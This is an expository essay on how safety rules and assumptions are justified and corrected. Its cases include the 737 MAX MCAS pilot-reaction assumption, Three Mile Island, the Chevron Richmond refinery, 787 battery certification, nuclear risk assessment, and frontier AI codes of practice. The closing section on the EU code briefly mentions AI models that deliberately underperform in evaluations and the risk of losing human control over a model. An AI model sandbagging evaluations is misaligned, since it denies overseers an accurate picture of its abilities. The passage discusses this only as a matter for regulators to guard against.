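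"Almost at once" meant about four seconds. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees per second, so before the pilot responded it would move

0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees,

which a pilot could easily overcome.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by a panel from the FAA, NASA and foreign regulators, traces the four seconds to instructions for test pilots. The figure consists of one second to recognize a malfunction and three to react. Test pilots must wait three seconds after noticing a failure before they correct it, to allow for the slower response of an ordinary crew. Manufacturers came to treat this wait as a prediction of how quickly airline pilots would respond. But a test pilot knows exactly which failure is coming and what to do about it, while an airline pilot expects a routine flight.

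The panel traced the three seconds at least as far back as a 1968 circular on autopilots, written when crews watched them constantly. It found no studies that supported either number and several that contradicted them. In FAA studies, private and other non-airline pilots took many seconds, and sometimes minutes, to recognize and respond to malfunctions. A NASA study of airline pilots also found much longer times than the guidance gave, even for events the pilots expected. The guidance acknowledged that recognition times vary, but manufacturers had to justify their figure only if it was less than one second.

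*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a simulator test that Boeing ran in 2012 with two of its own pilots. The test simulated MCAS activating by mistake during a tightening turn. One pilot responded in about four seconds, while the other took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic". An engineer asked colleagues whether they should classify the failure as catastrophic "with the assumption that not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough". Boeing mentioned the ten-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but could find no record that it had shown any of them to the FAA. The 737 MAX's chief engineer told the committee that he had not known about the ten-second result when he approved MCAS.

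No studies supported the four-second rule, and one of the first two pilots Boeing tested took longer than four seconds. That test result has limits, because two pilots are a tiny sample and a tightening turn is harder to manage than level flight.

### What the crews faced

Another weakness of Boeing's later simulator tests was that they did not simulate the faulty sensor that would trigger MCAS. Engineers only made the stabilizer move as MCAS would move it, so the pilots felt the nose drop and saw the trim wheel turn, with nothing else to distract them. On a real airplane the same sensor feeds other systems, so when it fails, the captain's control column also shakes to warn of a stall, and alerts show that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagree.

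FAA guidance let manufacturers assume that crews would respond correctly, partly on the condition that the warnings were designed to minimize crew errors. The NTSB found that Boeing had never examined how the combined alerts would affect a crew's ability to choose the right procedure. Boeing's assumption about crew response was a weak warrant, and Boeing had not checked whether a rebuttal applied.

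On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air crew in Indonesia experienced this failure. After MCAS lowered the nose several times, the captain turned off the electric motor that moves the stabilizer, and the crew flew to their destination trimming the airplane by hand. The captain told an engineer about a warning light and the disagreeing airspeed and altitude readings. The next morning a different crew took off in the same airplane. MCAS lowered the nose more than twenty times in six minutes, and the pilots countered all but the last few. The airplane crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

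The emergency airworthiness directive that the FAA issued on 7 November described the symptoms of a faulty sensor and told pilots to turn off the stabilizer motor and leave it off. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that the FAA projected as many as 15 more fatal accidents over the model's service life without a fix. According to the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, the agency let the airplane keep flying because it believed that 99 crews out of 100 could follow the directive and react within ten seconds. The FAA had raised the assumed reaction time from four seconds to ten and given pilots better instructions, but the airplane's safety still depended on an untested prediction about how pilots would respond.

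On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight had the same kind of failure. The first MCAS command moved the stabilizer about 2.4 degrees in nine seconds. The crew discussed the switches that turn off the stabilizer motor and apparently used them, but the airplane was already badly out of trim. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* describes how air pressure on the tail made the hand wheel hard to turn. The pilots turned the motor back on, MCAS lowered the nose again, and the airplane crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

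In 2016, Boeing's experts had considered repeated activation and decided that crews would manage it with well-understood techniques. One of the three crews did manage it, but the NTSB found that all three had responded differently from each other and from what Boeing had assumed. An assumption about pilots in general has to hold for whichever crew is flying. CBS News reported that Boeing later acknowledged its assumptions about response times were wrong.

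### What changed after the crashes

Regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months. The first two safety issues in the FAA's review (2021) were that MCAS relied on a single sensor and that it issued repeated commands. The new software compares both sensors and activates only once each time they indicate a steep angle.

The general rule took much longer to change. In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA:

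- Two would require Boeing and other manufacturers to reconsider every safety assessment that assumed an immediate, correct response from the pilot, taking account of all the alerts that might sound at once.
- One asked the FAA to tell foreign regulators about the problem.
- Two called for proper methods of testing assumptions about pilots, and for rules that require manufacturers to use them.
- Two called for cockpit systems that direct pilots to the most urgent action when many alerts sound together, first as a design standard and then as a requirement.

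The international panel asked for recognition and reaction times based on scientific studies. It also urged the FAA to finish updating its central rule on system safety, 14 CFR 25.1309, as an advisory group had recommended in 2001. European regulators had adopted the group's changes in October 2003, according to a NIST database of standards cited in regulations. The FAA adopted its version almost 21 years later, in *System Safety Assessments* (2024). An updated rule would not have been enough, though, because European regulators, who already had one, also approved the 737 MAX, relying heavily on the FAA's work.

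The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, the guidance that accompanies the new rule, has a section on how manufacturers should justify their assumptions. Separately, the FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) requires more companies, including aircraft manufacturers, to look for hazards systematically. A working group of the manufacturers' association, GAMA (2023), made 15 recommendations on human factors, and pilot response time was one of its twelve topics. Broderick's *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update* reports that the FAA aimed to issue new guidance on pilot reaction times by the end of 2025, more than six years after the second crash.

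By 2026 the FAA was also trying to make certification faster. *Transport Airplane and Propulsion Certification Modernization* (2026), a Department of Transportation proposal published on 26 June, would reduce the number of special conditions and exemptions manufacturers need. This is reasonable where the FAA has written the same special condition many times and can turn it into an ordinary rule. But the international panel had wanted more individual scrutiny of unfamiliar features. It believed that FAA specialists would probably have required an issue paper if they had fully understood MCAS, and that the paper would probably have exposed the danger.

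### Three Mile Island and the warning from Ohio

The worst accident at an American commercial nuclear plant also involved a rule that was sound in most circumstances. Early on 28 March 1979, a pump failure shut down the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened to release pressure, as it should have, and then stuck open. A control room light indicated that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Emergency pumps started automatically to replace it, but the operators cut back their flow, and about half of the reactor core melted.

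They did so because they judged the amount of water in the reactor by the level in the pressurizer, a connected tank that normally holds both water and steam. When the level in the tank is high, the reactor usually has plenty of water. But the stuck valve was at the top of this tank. As the pressure fell, water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam forced water up into the tank, so the level there rose while the reactor was losing water. The operators' training had stressed not letting the tank fill completely, so they reduced the flow.

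The same thing had happened 18 months earlier. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators also saw the level rise and cut back the emergency water. Fortunately, the reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power, and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes.

Several people understood what this meant. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, wrote a memorandum urging the company to tell operators not to cut back the water too soon. Colleagues who dealt with customers worried that his instructions might overfill the system and damage it. They asked another department for an opinion, and the question was still unresolved when the accident at Three Mile Island happened. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, spent months pressing his concerns about Davis-Besse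 and reached two of the agency's commissioners less than a week before the accident. The presidential commission that investigated it, chaired by John Kemeny, found that neither the industry nor the NRC had a systematic way of learning from experience at operating plants. Nobody was responsible for working out what an incident at one plant meant for other reactors and making sure their operators heard about it.

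The commission also criticized the NRC's preoccupation with large accidents, such as the sudden break of a reactor's biggest pipe. Regulators had assumed that a plant able to survive those could survive smaller leaks. That is plausible for pumps and pipes, but operators can misread a small leak for hours, whereas a large break is obvious.

The NRC published its action plan in May 1980 and a clarified list of requirements that November. Plants had to install instruments that showed the actual position of relief valves and how close the cooling water was to boiling. They also had to put a technical adviser on each shift and write emergency procedures that operators could follow without first diagnosing the accident correctly. The agency set up an office to analyze operating data from all plants. Its first director, Carlyle Michelson, had warned before the accident that the water level in the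 pressurizer could mislead operators.

The electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. INPO collects reports of incidents, tells every plant which lessons apply to it, and inspects how each plant operates, using teams that include experienced staff from other plants. It has no legal power, but its ratings affect what a plant pays for insurance, and company executives see how their plants compare with others. The companies had a strong reason to cooperate, because another serious accident anywhere could have closed all their plants.

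INPO keeps its evaluations confidential so that plant staff will speak openly. As with ASRS, confidentiality probably brings out more information, but it also keeps outsiders from judging how good the evaluations are. They can miss serious problems. In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The leak had continued for years, and neither INPO's evaluations nor the NRC's inspections had revealed it.

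### Chevron Richmond and the word "should"

The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) investigates accidents at American chemical plants and refineries and, like the NTSB, can only make recommendations. Its investigation of a fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, concerned a hazard the industry had already described in a published document.

On 6 August 2012 an eight-inch pipe burst and released hot oil, which formed a vapor cloud around 19 workers and then caught fire. All of them escaped, but about 15,000 people from the surrounding area sought medical treatment in the following weeks. Sulfur compounds in the oil had corroded away about 90 percent of the pipe wall's thickness near the rupture.

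Carbon steel with very little silicon corrodes much faster in this way, and silicon content can vary between sections of old pipe. Inspectors at Richmond had regularly measured the pipe's wall thickness, but mainly at elbows and fittings, which tend to contain more silicon. They relied on the rule that if a pipe is thick enough at the measured points, the rest can be assumed to be thick enough too. The section that burst was a low-silicon piece between those points.

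Chevron's specialists knew about the problem. They had considerable influence on a 2009 document from the American Petroleum Institute (API), a trade association, about avoiding this kind of corrosion. That year they also advised the company's refineries to inspect every section of vulnerable pipe. The Richmond refinery had not followed this advice on this line, although another low-silicon pipe had failed and caused a fire in the same unit in 2007.

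The CSB criticized API's document for its permissive language. The document described good inspection practices but set no minimum, so a refinery could leave some sections uninspected and still say it had followed the guidance. The CSB recommended that API turn the advice into requirements. Requirements would have given Richmond's engineers a stronger argument when they asked for money, and given government inspectors something to cite. But a committee of refiners might have been less willing to approve them, because refiners would have had to pay for the inspections. And managers who disregarded their own company's experts might not have obeyed a trade association either.

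API did not have to accept the recommendation, and in 2016 OSHA reduced the weight that inspectors give to "should". The binding change came from California, which since October 2017 has required its refineries to review how their equipment can corrode or crack, and to consider removing hazards before relying on procedures to control them. The federal process safety rule does not require this of refineries in other states.

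### Why lessons arrive late or go unused

Some recommendations fail because the recipient disagrees. The NTSB classifies these as "Closed–Unacceptable Action" when it has no further evidence to offer and thinks more letters would not change the recipient's mind. In its report on the 2009 Colgan Air crash, which killed 50 people near Buffalo, New York, the NTSB put at least six earlier recommendations, some from 2003, into "unacceptable" categories.

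The FAA can be justified in refusing an NTSB recommendation. It must weigh the costs of a rule against its benefits and defend the result in court, while the NTSB does not have to find the money for what it recommends. Separating investigation from regulation ensures that someone will argue for safety without compromise, and that the regulator will reject some of those arguments.

The NTSB can at least keep repeating its recommendations. It has argued since 2008 that aircraft should carry ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided over the Potomac River in Washington, killing 67 people. After its investigation, the NTSB (2026) also made recommendations about the design of helicopter routes and the practice of relying on pilots to see and avoid each other. When Congress took up a bill in response, the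 NTSB objected that the bill fell short of its recommendations because it included exemptions and used the vague term "collision mitigation" technology.

Accidents are a poor test of a warrant when they are rare. The 737 MAX carried passengers for 17 months before its first crash, and throughout that time its record seemed to support the four-second rule. Less serious incidents happen more often and can test a warrant sooner. Another crew had met the same problem and survived it six weeks before the TWA 514 crash, 18 months before Three Mile Island and one day before the Lion Air crash. A better reporting system could plausibly have prevented the first two accidents. No committee could have acted in time to prevent the third, and only a mechanic or an airline manager who understood what the previous day's captain had been through could have kept the airplane on the ground.

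Investigators also tend to correct the particular failure they have just studied. The directive issued after the Lion Air crash explained how pilots could recognize a faulty sensor, but did not address whether they could reliably do what it required. The broader reforms after 2019 dealt mostly with how the FAA approves designs. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had not reinstalled four bolts, although the design was sound. The House committee had already devoted a chapter of its 2020 report to production pressure at that factory.

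## How a new technology gets its first accepted warrants

Industries correct their existing rules after accidents, but a new technology arrives before there are rules for it. In September 2004 Boeing told the FAA that it wanted to use lithium-ion batteries on the 787, which looked likely to be the first large airliner with them permanently installed. The FAA's battery rules covered older types. It had written rules for nickel-cadmium batteries in 1977 and 1978, after they caused fires and failures in small airplanes. For lithium-ion batteries, it wanted requirements in place before the 787 flew.

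### From issue paper to general rule

When a "novel or unusual" design feature makes the existing standards inadequate, US aviation law requires the FAA to write special conditions that provide an equivalent level of safety. Equivalence is hard to judge for a new technology because nobody yet knows how often it fails.

The work starts with an issue paper, in which FAA engineers explain why the rules do not fit and develop a remedy with the applicant. The paper on the 787's batteries, dated 31 March 2006, said that commercial aviation had little experience with lithium-ion cells, but that makers of mobile phones and electric vehicles had already had problems with them. Overcharging the cells or draining them too far could damage them, and their liquid electrolyte could burn. They were also much more prone than older batteries to thermal runaway, in which a cell's own heat drives its temperature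 and pressure up uncontrollably.

The FAA published proposed conditions in April 2007 and final ones that autumn. Only the Air Line Pilots Association commented. It asked, among other things, for assurance that toxic or explosive gas from a battery could not enter the cabin, and insisted that a battery fire was unacceptable in any situation. The FAA made no changes, replying that its conditions already dealt with these concerns.

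Special conditions bind the manufacturer as firmly as a regulation does, but only for the model they name. The FAA describes the 787's special conditions as "not a rule of general applicability". Other manufacturers can still use them as a precedent. The FAA's *Q1 2026 Transport Airplane Issues List* (2026) contains 172 subjects on which a maker of large airplanes may need to consult the agency, from sideways-facing seats to cooktops. For many of these, the FAA invites applicants to propose conditions similar to those it has recently issued to other applicants.

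After enough repetition, a special condition can become a general rule. Some airplanes have automatic controls that affect the loads on the structure, so a failure in the controls could leave a wing carrying more than its designers intended. The FAA's *Q1 2024 Transport Airplane Issues List* (2024) told manufacturers they needed special conditions for such systems. By March 2026 they could comply with a new regulation, section 25.302, instead. The substitutes for service experience that the FAA devised for the Boeing 777 also led to a standing method that any manufacturer can use to seek early ETOPS approval.

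### Nine conditions and one assumption

The FAA set nine special conditions for the 787's lithium-ion batteries. Several concerned charging, warnings to the crew, and maintenance. The second condition required a design that would "preclude the occurrence of self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure", which describes thermal runaway. The FAA had identified the right danger more than five years before the first fire. But the condition did not specify a test, so Boeing and the FAA still had to agree on what evidence would show that the battery met it.

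The battery consisted of eight cells in an aluminum case. The Japanese company GS Yuasa made it under contract to the French firm Thales, which supplied the power conversion system to Boeing. Each 787 carried two of these batteries, and one of them started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail.

Boeing's safety assessment treated smoke with fire as catastrophic and smoke without fire as hazardous. Boeing identified overcharging as the only known way to cause a fire and added protections to make overcharging extremely improbable. It assumed that a short circuit inside a cell would make only that cell vent, releasing smoke but no flames. According to the NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), Boeing neither stated this assumption explicitly in the assessment nor justified it there.

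The main evidence was a test that GS Yuasa ran in November 2006. Engineers drove a steel nail into one cell of a fully charged battery to create a short circuit. The cell smoked and its neighbors warmed up, but none of them vented. After the 2013 fires, American and Japanese investigators repeated the test under other conditions.

| Who ran the nail test | Temperature | Case electrically grounded, as on the airplane? | Did the failure spread? |
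|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | About 10–15°C | No | No |
| Underwriters Laboratories, for the NTSB | 11–14°C | Yes | No |
| Underwriters Laboratories, for the NTSB | 70°C | No | Yes, to every cell |
| Japan Transport Safety Board | 30°C | No | No |
| Japan Transport Safety Board | 30°C | Yes | Yes |
| Japan Transport Safety Board | 70°C | Yes | Yes |

The 2006 test used a cool, ungrounded battery, and in that condition the failure tends not to spread. The battery's temperature was typical of the compartment where it would sit, but its permitted maximum was 70°C. The test also used a preproduction design, and the NTSB found no records that it was repeated. The test supported a much narrower rule than the one Boeing needed.

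Boeing had even based the 70°C limit on older technology, setting it at the maximum for the nickel-cadmium batteries on its other airplanes. Tests after the fires showed that the 787's lithium-ion cells began to heat themselves at 62°C.

Two earlier battery failures had been warnings. In the same month as the nail test, a development battery caught fire while charging at a supplier's building. Investigators suspected an internal short circuit followed by overcharging of at least one other cell. In July 2009 a cell vented during a test of the whole electrical system, probably also because of an internal short circuit. The companies responded by improving the protections against improper charging and discharging. The 2009 failure did not spread, but the NTSB thought this should not have counted as confirmation of the nail test, because nobody had designed the 2009 test to find out whether a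 failure would spread.

### One in ten million

Boeing also had to estimate how often a cell would vent. GS Yuasa had about 14,000 industrial lithium-ion cells of similar construction in service, and none had failed. Boeing used this record to derive a rate of about one venting event in 10 million flight hours.

There may have been enough data. Fourteen thousand cells would make 1,750 eight-cell batteries. If each had run for two years, they would have accumulated about 30 million battery-hours, and by the 3/n rule, that many hours without a failure support a failure rate of at most one per 10 million battery-hours. But the rule assumes that the new conditions resemble the old ones. The NTSB found no documented analysis comparing the workload or environment of an industrial cell with those of a cell on an airliner.

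On 7 January 2013, cleaners found smoke in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston, and a mechanic saw flames at the battery for the auxiliary power unit. The airplane had flown 169 hours. Nine days later, the main battery failed on an All Nippon Airways 787 shortly after takeoff, and the crew made an emergency landing. The 787 fleet had flown fewer than 52,000 hours in total. With two batteries per airplane, Boeing's estimated failure rate implied about 0.01 failures in that time, and the chance of two or more would have been roughly one in 20,000.

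Two events are few for estimating a rate, but they were plenty for rejecting this one. The FAA grounded American 787s the same day.

### What the investigators found, and what replaced the assumption

In Boston, a short circuit in one cell had led to thermal runaway that spread through the battery. The NTSB could not determine what caused the short circuit because the fire had destroyed the evidence. It blamed Boeing for not designing against the worst effects of such a failure, and the FAA for not noticing this flaw in the design.

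FAA engineers had not required a thermal runaway test, because they had not recognized that a short circuit in one cell could set off the others. Their guidance also did not clearly explain how to trace each special condition to the test or report that would satisfy it. Investigators who visited GS Yuasa's factory saw welding debris and wrinkled cell windings, either of which could lead to a short circuit, and an inspection process that could not reliably detect either defect. The FAA had never audited the factory. Its certification office regarded the battery as a redundant system, so the software that selects suppliers for evaluation had not selected the company.

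In May 2014 the NTSB asked the FAA to require a test that forces one battery cell into thermal runaway, with the battery installed as it would be on the airplane and under the conditions that produce the worst result. It also recommended that a panel of independent experts advise on how to certify new technology, starting early enough in a program to affect the tests.

Boeing's redesign had three layers. Changes to the charger and to manufacturing made a cell less likely to fail, and insulation between cells made a failure less likely to spread. The third layer was a sealed stainless steel enclosure with a duct that would carry heat and smoke out of the airplane even if the whole battery failed. The duct also met a request the pilots' association had made in 2007.

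The FAA approved these changes in April 2013 although nobody knew why the cells had shorted. This was reasonable because the safety argument no longer depended on knowing the cause. Instead of assuming that one cell's failure does not spread, the argument now used a warrant that engineers could test directly, that a strong enough box with a vent protects the airplane whether or not the failure spreads. In January 2014 a cell vented in a modified battery on a 787 at Narita airport, near Tokyo, and the damage stayed inside the enclosure.

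In December 2017, RTCA issued DO-311A, a revised standard for rechargeable lithium batteries. It includes tests that deliberately drive cells into thermal runaway to see whether the battery contains the effects. A manufacturer can now start from a published procedure, whereas GS Yuasa had to devise its own.

The special conditions have not become a general rule for large airplanes. In March 2026 the FAA issued a set for the emergency lighting on some Textron business jets and still called rechargeable lithium batteries "novel or unusual", which now means only that the regulations do not mention them. For small airplanes, whose rules specify results instead of design details, the FAA's *Q1 2026 Small Airplane Issues List* (2026) directs applicants to two standing position papers. One sets safety objectives for lithium batteries, and the other explains how to show that a design meets them.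 An applicant that follows both needs no special condition.

### Counting the ways a reactor can fail

A new method of analysis also has to be accepted, which took more than 25 years for probabilistic risk assessment. American regulators had traditionally asked whether a reactor could survive a fixed list of accidents. With the new method, analysts identify what could go wrong and estimate how often it would happen and what the consequences would be.

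Suppose a plant loses its outside power once in ten years. It has two emergency generators, each of which fails to start once in 100 attempts, and a steam-driven pump that fails once in 20. If all the failures are independent, the plant loses its cooling at a rate of

0.1 × 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/20 = 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year,

or once in 2 million years. Now suppose that one generator failure in ten has a cause that disables both, such as bad fuel. The chance of losing both is then about one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000, and the result is ten times worse. A real assessment combines thousands of such sequences, and its answer depends heavily on the data and on how analysts treat shared causes.

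The first full assessment was the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400) of 1975. A team under Norman Rasmussen, an MIT engineer, studied two plants and estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. The study also found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk than the sudden break of a large pipe. But its executive summary drew most of the attention by comparing the danger from 100 reactors with that from meteorites.

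Critics attacked the study's numbers, and the NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review them. In 1978 the group reported that the method was sound and should be used more widely, but that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The reviewers could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. They also found the study hard to follow and its peer review inadequate, and said its summary described the contents poorly. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable.

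Lewis's group had criticized one use of the warrant without rejecting the warrant itself, but many people at the NRC thought the whole subject was discredited. The accident at Three Mile Island then began with a small leak and operators' mistakes, as the study's ranking of risks would have suggested. One accident could not validate the estimate of once in 20,000 years, but it did show that the method could direct attention to dangers that the fixed list had neglected.

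Over the next decade, the method gained users who had a practical need for it. In the early 1980s, the owners of Indian Point, near New York, and Zion, near Chicago, commissioned assessments because they had to defend reactors close to large cities. In 1986 the NRC adopted safety goals, which gave engineers a standard to compare the results with. Two years later it asked all plant operators to examine their plants for severe accident risks, and nearly all used probabilistic methods.

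The NRC's successor to Rasmussen's study, NUREG-1150, covered five plants. Reviewers of its 1987 draft criticized how the team had collected and used expert opinion. The team redid the work with a formal procedure for questioning experts and recording their reasons, submitted a second draft for further review, and published the final version in 1990. For Surry, a Virginia plant that Rasmussen had also studied, the final version estimated an average of about four core-damage accidents in 100,000 years from failures inside the plant, with a plausible range from less than one to about 13. The average was close to Rasmussen's figure, but NUREG-1150 gave a better account of how far wrong the estimate might be.

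In 1995 a policy statement committed the NRC to using the method more widely, as far as the data and techniques could support it, and as a complement to the traditional rules. Several plants served as pilots. Comanche Peak in Texas, for example, used risk estimates to decide how often to test pumps and valves. Regulatory Guide 1.174 followed in 1998. It tells a plant how to use an assessment to justify a change to the basis of its license:

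| Increase in the yearly frequency of core damage | The NRC's usual response |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | Considers the change |
| Between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 | Considers it if the plant's total is below about 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Normally does not consider it |

Even when the number is small, the change must preserve several independent layers of protection and adequate safety margins, and the plant must monitor the results. The NRC had thus accepted a limited warrant, under which an assessment may support a small change to a plant that other rules already protect but cannot by itself establish that the plant is safe.

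ASME published a consensus standard for probabilistic risk assessments in 2002, 27 years after Rasmussen's report, and the NRC endorsed it for trial use in 2004, with exceptions. A regulator cannot rely on a risk estimate without knowing how well the analysts did their work, so the standard states what a competent assessment must contain, and peer reviewers check each plant's model against it.

### Neural networks in aircraft

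Machine learning is at a much earlier stage. Suppose a company wants a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to find the runway in a camera image. DO-178C expects programmers to trace their code to written requirements. But nobody can write down everything that makes a patch of pixels a runway, so the training images take the place of those requirements.

Code coverage tests are also less informative for a neural network. The network mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions with different numbers, so a handful of images can exercise nearly every statement and decision in the program. The developer could meet the Level A coverage requirement and learn almost nothing about which runways the network will fail to detect.

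In 2019 two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, combined their committees on AI in aviation, G-34 and WG-114. In 2021 the joint group published a statement of concerns that explained where existing standards fall short. Since then it has mainly worked on a standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for developing and certifying aircraft systems that use machine learning. The group limited the first version to networks that learn from labeled examples before installation and do not change afterwards. It excluded systems that continue to learn in flight because they would soon differ from the system the regulator approved.

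The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published the most detailed guidance on machine learning from a regulator. The second issue of its concept paper, from March 2024, covers systems that assist a person or work in a team with one. It leaves more autonomous systems for later and excludes systems that learn in operation. EASA asks developers to specify the conditions in which the system will work, show that their data represent those conditions, keep the test data separate from the training data, and estimate how well the network will perform on images it was not trained on. In November 2025 the agency turned much of this into a formal proposal and opened it for comment.

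These steps are sensible, but each relies on an unsettled warrant. By the 3/n rule, 30,000 correct answers in a row would support an error rate below one in 10,000. But successive frames from one landing are nearly identical, so 30,000 frames might represent only a few dozen independent trials. Engineers have no agreed way to work out how many independent trials a set of frames represents, or to decide when a set of images covers every kind of weather and runway a pilot may meet.

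The FAA was still deciding on machine learning case by case in the spring of 2026. In its March 2026 list for large airplanes, it tells anyone planning to use machine learning to contact the agency, and warns that an issue paper may be necessary. It puts machine learning in a category defined as "No standards or guidance in place yet." The FAA gives makers of small airplanes the same advice, and says it is drafting policy on autopilots that adapt their own behavior. Standards work on general-purpose AI models is separate.

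### An experiment on the public?

Passengers on the first 787s were helping to test the assumption about the battery without having been asked. Graydon and Holloway's term "unplanned experiment" fits a new technology even better than an old standard. The public could comment on the special conditions but not on the nail test, which turned out to be the weak part.

Regulators cannot avoid the problem by waiting for proof, because much of the evidence comes only from use. Later reactor assessments were more credible than Rasmussen's because they had operating data on pumps and valves, which no laboratory could have supplied. Keeping the older technology also carries risks, as the fires that led to the nickel-cadmium rules show. It therefore makes more sense to object to how regulators conduct the experiment than to the experiment itself.

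A regulator can limit the harm if a new warrant proves false. The NTSB's most important criticism of Boeing's assessment was that it did not consider what would happen if its assumption was wrong. The steel enclosure addressed that possibility. Regulatory Guide 1.174 also limits the harm, by permitting only small increases in risk and keeping the older protections in place. For the runway network, a regulator could let it advise pilots who can see the runway, or have a conventional system check its answers, before anyone depends on it in fog.

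A regulator can also get early criticism from people with no stake in the answer. Lewis's group reported three years after Rasmussen's study, when the NRC had already endorsed the study's summary. The 787's battery had no comparable review until after the fires. An independent panel in 2006 might well have asked GS Yuasa to repeat the nail-penetration test with the battery warm and its case grounded.

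## Frontier AI: standards, codes of practice and regulators

Suppose a frontier AI developer wants to know whether its new model would help a beginner produce a biological weapon. It asks volunteers with no training in biology to plan a laboratory procedure. Ten percent of those who use only the internet succeed, compared with 25 percent of those who also use the model. To draw a conclusion about safety, the developer needs a warrant, such as the rule that a model is safe to release if it no more than triples beginners' success rate. A second developer might set the limit at double. With the same results, the first developer would release the model and the second would hold it back.

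An engineer can look up the allowable stress for a pressure vessel wall. As of December 2026, none of the main AI standards, codes and laws contains an equivalent number. Developers choose their own, and the rules differ in how much a developer must disclose about its choice and whether any official can object to it.

### Standards for management

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, resembles the quality-management standards that factories have used for decades. A company must adopt a policy on AI, assign responsibilities, assess risks, set criteria for accepting them, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. An accredited outside firm can then certify the company, and Anthropic has held a certificate since January 2025. Both developers in the example could get one, because the standard requires them to set and apply criteria but does not specify the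 volunteer test or the pass level.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework groups the work of managing AI risk under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage), and NIST states that it does not prescribe how much risk to tolerate. NIST has also drafted more technical guidance on limiting the misuse of powerful models and on running automated benchmarks. This guidance could help a developer run a sound test, but the developer would still have to decide what result is good enough.

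The EU planned to give its AI standards more legal force. Under the AI Act, a company that follows a "harmonized" standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. A harmonized standard is one that the European Commission requested and then listed in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission wanted the AI standards by April 2025, but the standards committees missed that date, and the first draft, on quality management, reached public comment only in October 2025. The EU has since postponed the rules the standards support. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

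Those standards would not settle the question about the volunteer study even if they were finished. They cover "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or marking exams, rather than the most capable models as such. These uses vary so much that a general standard can hardly set one error rate for all of them. It mostly has to describe how providers should choose and justify their own.

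The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, has published reports on how its members set capability thresholds, test models and choose safeguards. The reports discuss actual tests but describe a range of methods and set no common pass level. The most similar documents in the older industries are the Chlorine Institute's pamphlets, which OSHA lets chemical plants rely on. But people had been handling chlorine, and learning from leaks, for generations, while the Forum was founded only in 2023.

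### The EU code: the developer sets the limit

The AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms that come from what those models can do. It says little about how to do this, and the detail is in a chapter of a voluntary code, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025). Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting and took comments from companies and others. Unlike an ASME committee, they did not need a two-thirds vote of the affected parties.

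A developer that signs the code must examine at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people. For each danger it defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. It describes the safeguards each tier would require, explains why they would keep the risk acceptable, and adds a safety margin. It may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. The developer chooses the boundaries of the tiers, so a tier could begin when a model doubles beginners' success or when it triples it, but the developer must defend its choice in writing.

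The developer must set out this defense in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, before putting the model on the market. The report must state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Boeing's assessment of the 787 battery would not have met this requirement, because it left an assumption about cell failures unstated.

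The European Commission's chapter specifies how to run a test more precisely than what counts as passing. Evaluators must work at least as hard to bring out a model's abilities as likely attackers would, and must guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. The code gives 20 working days or more as an appropriate time for an evaluation, for most risks and methods. The developer must give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the office does not see only examples the developer chose.

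The rules on protecting models from theft are even more specific. They list measures such as encrypting stored models with at least 256-bit security and checking at least every six months who has access. A developer may replace many of these measures with others that achieve the same objective, much as an airplane maker may propose its own means of compliance. The extra detail is understandable because engineers have spent decades learning how intruders break into computer networks, but only a few years studying how much a chatbot helps someone who wants to poison people.

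### "State of the art"

Signatories promise evaluations and risk estimates that are at least "state of the art". The European Commission's text defines this as the forefront of research, governance and technology that "goes beyond best practice". A less advanced method is enough if it can conclusively rule out the risk.

British inspectors, by contrast, normally ask for recognized good practice, not whatever the leading firms do. That works because most British industries have plenty of recognized good practice. AI developers have very little, so the code refers to what the leading developers do instead.

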